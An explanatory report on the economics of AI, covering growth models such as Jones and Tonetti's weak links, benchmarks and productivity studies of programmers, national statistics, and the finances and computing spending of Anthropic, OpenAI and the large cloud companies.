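The columns in which workers move overstate the gain in output, since they treat a redundant accountant as immediately as good a nurse or electrician as anyone already doing the job. The other columns understate it, as do Jones and Tonetti's most quoted examples, which leave out anything the displaced office workers might go on to produce. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited productivity in software, about 2% of GDP, would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and that unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by only 18% at an elasticity of 0.3.

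### From weak links to a growth forecast

Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back output. To forecast growth, they estimated how quickly machines had replaced people in the past. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation had stopped in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity. On this account, better machines add little to growth unless they also spread to new tasks.

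They then simulated the future twice. In one version machines go on improving as they have across private business since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, is close to 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people, in which case it eventually falls to 0.5%. (No real economy can have infinite income. The date marks the point at which the equations stop describing anything.)

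The slow version is less reassuring than it looks. Whether growth explodes depends on a number that the paper calls Φ, which combines how hard ideas are to find, how much machines gain from them, and how much of production uses machines. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Below 1, with population growing at rate n, growth settles in the long run at

Φn / (1 − Φ).

In the slow version, Φ is 0.95, so with population growing by 1% a year, economic growth would eventually reach 19% a year, though this would take centuries. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and 0.98 would give 49%. The historical figures aren't precise enough to distinguish between these values. If ChatGPT had overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, a possibility the paper tests for its historical results, Φ would be nearer 0.6 and long-run growth about 1.3%. The draft warns that its numbers may change.

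The elasticity of 0.3 is also an indirect estimate, based on studies of how easily firms swap capital for labour. These studies mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit because firms also swap by automating new tasks. This seems reasonable, and the falling income share of computers supports a value below 1. But all the evidence comes from machines that could each do only a narrow range of jobs.

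### Nordhaus looks for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; final version 2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus tested whether explosive growth was already on its way. He uses "singularity" for a point after which growth rises sharply as improvements in computing spread through the economy. He thinks the main question is how easily information can replace other inputs. According to the economist Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, Nordhaus's simulation has a fixed number of workers, capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between labour and information capital. Because this elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

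Nordhaus derived six predictions for such an economy, which *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises. Two of them are that productivity growth should speed up and that the share of income going to owners of capital should approach 100%. Productivity growth was slowing instead. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, Nordhaus found that the best estimates contradicted four of the six predictions. He concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100.

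Newer figures make one of the tests less conclusive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's share of American private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, which is the predicted direction. At that pace, it would take about another 150 years to reach 100%.

Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that no growth explosion was under way when he wrote, but weaker evidence about whether one will be under way in 2050. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, an economy that will one day automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will, so the tests could not distinguish them during that time. In their fast simulation, growth picks up within a few years, so the tests would soon detect it.

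### Wages once computers can do any job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo of Yale (2025) starts with AGI already built, which is where the others end. He defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if growth can't continue without it, and supplementary if growth can. In his model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work as computing power expands. Output then grows in proportion to computing power and labour, so growth can be explosive only if people can keep building computers at an explosive rate.

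According to Fortune (2026), he thinks machines may never replace much of today's work, because it isn't important enough to spend computing power on.

People could therefore stay employed, but their wages would approach the cost of having a computer do the same work. If the computing power needed to replace a bookkeeper for an hour could earn $8 in its next best use, the bookkeeper's hourly wage would move towards $8, which might be more or less than bookkeepers earn now. In either case, labour's share of total income would fall towards zero, because computing power can be expanded in a way the workforce can't. If total income grew from 100 to 10,000 while workers' earnings stayed at 60, workers as a group would be no poorer, but their share would fall from 60% to 0.6% and the rest would go to the owners of the computers.

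Restrepo describes the end of the process but gives no date for it. In *Discussion*, a commentary on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise him for defining AGI in economic terms. OpenAI's charter also defines it that way, but Restrepo's definition is much stricter because it covers all valuable work, while the charter's covers only most of it.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

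The loop operates at AI companies, which use their own systems to build the next ones. People call this recursive self-improvement, but some use the term for any help that AI gives its makers and others for a system that improves itself with no human involved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks the more precise question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Even full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee continued acceleration, because good ideas might run out faster than AI got better at finding them.

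They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and derive this condition for an acceleration that sustains itself:

return to research × extra research per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. One unit of algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by about 2.7, which adds around 6.5 points to the index. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point must make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

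The actual gain in productivity appears to be about 9% a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They also think the gain per point is rising, so the average since early 2025 probably understates the current gain.

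Better data could easily change this result. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. The paper also lists an estimate of ten times a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%, if nothing else in the formula changed. A low estimate of 2.5 times would raise it to 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

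In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Outside forecasters have mostly thought such an acceleration unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8%.

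Several things could stop an acceleration after it begins. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. If new ideas need tests on that scale, a company with a million AI agents doing research would still have to wait for chips. The easy improvements could also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The paper responds to observers who think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

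An acceleration might also stay within a few fields. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and it could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. GDP growth might then hardly change, though they add that a narrow system could discover a better way of learning that works in every field.

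### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. The AI experts included policy researchers and employees of AI companies.

The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that government and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run and the 1.7% they expect in the long run. Over 25 years, growing at 2.5% instead of 1.7% would make the economy about 22% larger. That is considerably more optimistic than Acemoglu's estimate, but far from explosive growth. The median AI company employee gave the same forecast as the median economist, even though the companies' leaders talk of much faster growth.

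The average economist surveyed put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises the slow scenario as one in which AI is a capable assistant to people. In the rapid scenario, to which economists gave about a 14% chance, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. If the rapid scenario came true, experts expected growth of around 4%, which would make the economy about 75% larger than the long-run baseline after 25 years.

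These answers show that few specialists expect the survey's rapid scenario to lead quickly to Davidson's loop. They don't settle the argument about explosive growth, because the scenario covers "many" tasks, while the loop needs AI that can replace workers almost everywhere.

### Where the two camps part

Economists and AI optimists both accept that bottlenecks exist, but *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay on Jones and Tonetti's work, attributes their disagreement largely to the importance economists give to them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth can explode once the last bottleneck is gone. The two camps differ over whether any tasks will stay with people, and for how long. Jones and Tonetti suggest some that might, such as helping a confused patient through the night, rewiring an old building or teaching a kindergarten class. Someone who expects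 capable, cheap robots soon after AGI will think most of these tasks will stay with people only temporarily. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones holds that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

The claim that AI will be able to do most paid work is therefore too weak to support a forecast of explosive growth. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers free to move, automating half of all tasks at most quadruples output. Spread over 30 years, that adds 4.7% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but is far below 30%. And if "most" leaves out physical work, as the looser definitions of AGI do, a large part of the economy keeps improving at its old pace.

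The speed of automation matters as much as the final share of tasks automated. Automating 90% of tasks with an elasticity of 0.3 multiplies output by 27 if workers move to the remaining tasks. Over 50 years that is about 7% growth a year, but over ten years it would be 39%, which is explosive by Davidson's definition even though a tenth of the tasks still need people. Bottlenecks limit the level of output in these models, but if that limit is high, growth can be very fast before output reaches it. Optimists tend to assume that firms will automate as soon as the technology works and that better AI will shorten the wait for robots and power stations. Most economists expect a pace closer to that of earlier machines, which took over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year in Jones and Tonetti's data.

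## What economic gains have been measured so far?

Acemoglu had to estimate AI's effect from two experiments with early tools. Researchers have since tested AI on a wide range of paid work and followed thousands of programmers as they began to use it. They found large gains on single tasks but much smaller gains in finished products. Nobody has yet shown a clear effect on national productivity.

### How much paid work can AI do?

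METR sums up a model's ability as a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

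*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the horizon from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very rough, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little data left to set an upper limit. METR now calls any result above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

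In November 2026, METR published results on a larger task set that included much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new task set also includes more open-ended work, on which the models did worse. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress was still exponential on tasks that a computer can check.

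The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

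OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the economy, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compared the model's work with a human's without knowing which was which. In autumn 2025 the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported that the model won or tied in 83%.

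The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, built a harder test from whole freelance projects, such as animations, game assets and architectural drawings, that clients had already paid people to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) counted a project as a success only if a reasonable client would have accepted the AI's work in place of the human's. The best agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps with little direction) succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That result is a year old, so it is poor evidence about the agents of late 2026. But it came from the same autumn as the GDPval score of nearly half, so much of the difference must come from the tests. GDPval gives a model clear instructions and the files it needs for one document, whereas a freelance client wants a finished product in the right format with nothing missing.

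Neither score accounts for cost. METR has tried to include it, using a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% of extra speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to work on the problem and calculated the budget above which a human would have been better value. That budget ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model, so AI was cheaper than people only for small improvements.

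In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), the critic Nathan Witkin objected that METR's tasks are too artificial to show whether AI will replace workers, because a computer scores every task, no colleagues are involved, and mistakes rarely have consequences. Records of AI's performance on real work avoid this problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished its own researchers' tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

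These rates are well below what METR's chart would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's data give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to each task, while someone who knows the code might need only a tenth of the time. Vague instructions and unreliable tools probably account for much of the rest. Naam gives convincing evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. But in seven months, OpenAI's agents more than doubled their success rate on the longest tasks, which is hard to reconcile with Witkin's view that the chart means almost nothing.

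Progress has therefore continued since GPT-4, and models can now handle more than a few minutes' work at a time, contrary to what some sceptics say. The more modest claim that people still have to choose the work and judge whether the result is good has held up.

### Programmers with and without AI

Programming offers the best evidence on productivity because developers adopted AI early and every change they make to a program leaves a dated record.

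The most famous result is now mostly out of date. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source software they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. In a second trial, begun later that year, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more. This trial probably understates the gain, because some developers had become unwilling to work without AI and withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. The first trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

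Longer-term evidence comes from a software company that tried to double its output with AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers that within a year they should each complete twice as many pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check and merge into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to account for other changes at the company.

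The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started, give estimates of 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that builds up over time. That seems right, but the size of the gain remains uncertain even in a careful study of one company.

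The developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Quality held up on the available measures. Colleagues merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% before, and the share that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Neither measure would show whether the code was slowly becoming harder to maintain. The company's bill for Claude Code, its main AI programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, which is still small compared with an engineer's salary.

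The company was also a favourable place to look for gains, since it put no limit on spending for AI tools and its managers were keen on them. Even there, AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Banks, airlines and governments have a great deal of old code.

### From more code to more useful software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software that anyone uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, from first draft to finished release. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been just as active in the same week a year earlier. This reduces the risk of crediting AI with the burst of work that led someone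 to try it. As a further check, they ran the same comparison on programming tools that don't use AI.

The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone. A commit is a small saved set of changes.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
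| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise, and a growing share had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones; the data don't show which. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the value.

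AI's boost to developers' output shrinks before release because people still have to decide what to build, check the code and put the parts together. Demirer and colleagues use the size of the drop at each stage to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. At 0.25, unlimited productivity in half of all tasks would raise output by only about 26% if no one changed jobs.

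Code review was the tightest bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company responded mostly by letting AI do the checking, which loosened the bottleneck but left its staff knowing less about their own code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and human reviewers more often approved changes without comment.

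A similar drop appears in AI research. In November 2026, METR published the findings of an 11-week investigation of work at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Over the preceding year, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's index of benchmark scores. METR thinks AI caused most of this acceleration, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. The two numbers measure different things, and the first comes from informal polls, so their ratio means little. Still, a doubling in the pace of AI progress would be a much larger effect than any researcher has found in ordinary business.

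### Company accounts and national statistics

Among companies in general, use of AI is rising faster than its reported effect on profit. "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future" (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms saying they use AI in the US Census Bureau's regular survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The survey question doesn't measure how heavily a firm uses AI, so a firm whose accountant occasionally queries a chatbot counts the same as one with a fully automated call centre.

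In McKinsey's survey "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own judgements, and McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has a reason to present AI as a problem that firms need help with. The flat profit figure is still notable, because the managers who approved the spending would presumably like to report a return.

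If AI were already making the whole economy more efficient, output per hour should be growing faster, and it is growing somewhat faster. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and was 2.1% higher than a year before. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

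AI may not explain the difference of 0.7 points, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT came out. Productivity growth also slowed while AI was spreading, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), and then to the latest 2.1%. The early figures are also imprecise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first gave 1.4% for the second quarter of 2026, and the bureau raised this to 2.1% three months later. That revision is as large as the difference between the two periods, though it concerns a single quarter.

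Some evidence suggests that AI has contributed to faster productivity growth. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* describes a 2025 Goldman Sachs analysis that found the improvement concentrated in technology, scientific research, engineering and consulting, where AI is easiest to use. The bank nevertheless called it "probably premature" to attribute all of the acceleration to AI. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* notes that economists blamed trade and immigration policy for weak hiring in 2025. When output grows while firms hire few people, output per hour rises whether or not AI is the cause.

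Even if the studies of programmers are right, a rough calculation suggests that the effect on GDP might be small. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If every developer produced 30% more finished software, each piece would need 23% less labour. Treating labour as the only input to software, Hulten's theorem implies that total output would rise by about 0.5% (2% × 23%). Spread over the four years since the first widely used tools appeared, that is little more than 0.1 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from routine revisions to GDP figures. AI would need to have similar effects in many other occupations before national statistics could clearly show them.

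### Gains that arrive late or escape the count

Optimists can reply that the statistics always miss the early stages of a new technology. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson made this argument in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021). Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces 100 units a year, then has ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI instead of producing. Statisticians record 90 units from 100 workers, so productivity appears to fall by 10%, although the ten have built something valuable. The next year all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Recorded productivity rises by 28%, partly because the previous year's figure left out the value of the redesign. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

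Something similar happened with computers. After correcting for such hidden investment in hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier research that found computers raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work, trained people and let lower-level staff make more decisions.

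The J-curve is a good reason not to treat weak statistics as proof that AI has failed. But they don't support the optimists either, because a technology that never produces gains would look the same in its early years. One way to distinguish delayed gains from no gains is to check whether the firms that started using AI earliest are improving faster than the rest. The developers in He and colleagues' study gained more the longer they used AI, which fits the J-curve, although heavy use may partly result from high output rather than cause it.

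GDP also omits benefits that people get without paying for them. A student who learns calculus from a free chatbot adds nothing to GDP, and one who cancels a paid tutor to do so reduces it. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. From the average answer, $98, and an estimated 82 million users, they calculated a benefit of about $97 billion for 2024. That is far more than users paid for these products that year, but only about a third of 1% of American GDP. The estimate also relies on survey answers, which may not match what people would actually accept.

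### Is AI a normal technology?

In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy about as gradually as electricity did, though they don't deny that it could eventually matter as much. They separate four stages: inventing better models, turning them into products, getting people to use the products, and changing organisations and laws to take advantage of them. A company can complete the first stage in months, but the last depends on how fast people and institutions can change, and better models do little to speed that up.

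Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example of slow adoption is electricity. Factory owners first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly in risky fields, because mistakes can do serious harm and regulators want proof. They cite a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospital use.

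People have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity. Firms don't need new buildings to use it, since it runs on computers they already own. He et al. cite surveys in which over 70% of developers said they used AI every day in 2026, and at the company they studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% in just over a year. AI companies' revenue has also grown several times over since 2024, which suggests that customers expect to benefit from what they buy.

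Narayanan and Kapoor answered an earlier version of this argument by distinguishing between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Their answer is less convincing for programmers in 2026, who use AI for most of their code, but it is still persuasive for other firms. More than three quarters of firms in the Census survey said they did not use AI at all. If the share using it keeps rising by four points every eight months, it will not reach half until about 2031.

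The argument therefore depends largely on whether firms can stop having people check AI's work. If people must keep reviewing everything, the number of reviewers will limit the gains however fast the models improve, and Narayanan and Kapoor will probably be right about the pace. If automated checking proves reliable, that limit could disappear quickly. METR's November tests are evidence against this happening soon in work that needs judgement, and Kapoor said he was not surprised that the models fell short there, according to Newsroom America. The shift has already begun in programming, where automated review overtook human review at the company He and colleagues studied within months of the order to double output. A hospital will need much better evidence before it does the same, because it has to answer to regulators and patients' families.

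## Can AI companies earn back what they are spending?

A technology can make its sellers rich without noticeably changing national statistics. An extra $400 billion of revenue a year would repay much of what the AI industry spent in 2026, yet it is less than half a percent of world output. The weak productivity figures therefore don't settle whether AI companies can earn back their spending. Until recently, outsiders had to judge this from leaks and the numbers companies chose to announce. In October 2026, Anthropic published its accounts so that it could sell shares to the public.

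### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, and reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 IPO prospectus shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Most of that loss, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for a fixed number of shares, initially worth $1 billion. If those shares triple in value, the company owes something worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid no cash. Most of Anthropic's loss therefore reflects a rise in how much investors valued the company.

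Anthropic's operating loss is a better measure of how the business is doing, because it compares revenue with the cost of computers, staff and everything else needed to run the company. The loss was $693 million in the first half, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million.

The profit lasted one quarter. From July to September, revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed "$5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments", which costs much more than computing power booked years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic prefers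 an "adjusted" figure that also excludes pay in shares. On that basis, profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19% the quarter before. Pay in shares is still a cost to the other shareholders, because it reduces their stake in the company.

Anthropic's growth was also slowing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second, and that price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Growth of 47% in a quarter is still more than most firms ever achieve in a year. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to Mint.

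It is harder to tell whether revenue will keep up with what Anthropic has promised to spend. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, that run until 2045, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports. Spread evenly, that would be about $47 billion a year, but $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, or 86% of October's run rate. Anthropic can pay that from the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September and the $107.3 billion it has raised since. But some of these contracts bind Anthropic for years, while its customers can cancel a subscription within weeks. Analysts at Goldman Sachs, one of the two banks that led the share sale, don't expect Anthropic to have positive free cash flow (the cash a business generates after paying for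 its long-lived assets) for a full year until 2030.

### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

OpenAI has published no such accounts, so its finances are harder to judge. "OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B" (Axios, September 2026) relied on unnamed sources for a figure that would have put OpenAI level with Anthropic. That figure now looks wrong, or at least measured differently. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in a November interview that the company had ended September with close to $50 billion in annualised revenue. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (2026) adds that annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's own outlook for the quarter, which must have been around $62 billion. The November figure also comes from unnamed sources, but unlike the Axios figure, it fits what Friar said on the record.

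Even the better number can mislead, because OpenAI calculates it by adding its active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. A busy month for programmers could raise the total even if no one has promised to buy as much again. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI declined to explain the calculation to her.

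People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the plateau was due in large part to GPT-6.2, a new model that disappointed users. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing quickly and that enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter. Two flat months after a poor product launch are weak evidence of a lasting stall, but they matter because OpenAI has planned for fast growth. It has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that would be nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current run rate. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for less than three years at that pace.

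### What one year of spending has to earn

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, so other companies pay for the buildings and chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect combined capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. In the first nine months their operations generated $498 billion in cash, and they spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Bank of America expects capital spending by the largest data-centre owners to reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record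 ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

How much revenue would repay such sums? SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, planned a further $88 billion for 2026, so $800 billion is a fair round number for the year. Suppose the assets last five years and investors want a 10% annual return. The calculation is the same as for a mortgage:

yearly payment = amount × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where r is the return and n the life of the assets in years. With $800 billion, 10% and five years, the payment is about $211 billion. In the first year $80 billion of this is the investors' return and the other $131 billion pays back part of the original sum. If half of revenue is left after running costs such as electricity and salaries, the industry has to bring in about $422 billion a year.

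Both assumptions make a large difference:

| Assets last | Needed each year after running costs | Revenue needed if 30% is left | If 50% is left | If 70% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $322bn | $1,072bn | $643bn | $460bn |
| 5 years | $211bn | $703bn | $422bn | $301bn |
| 6 years | $184bn | $612bn | $367bn | $262bn |
| 8 years | $150bn | $500bn | $300bn | $214bn |

Five years may be too short. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter technical spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% on data centres, which last from seven to 40. If the buildings last 20 years on average, the yearly payment falls to about $152 billion and the revenue needed to $305 billion. But those are accounting lives, and a chip that still works after four years can earn very little if newer chips do the same work with a fraction of the electricity.

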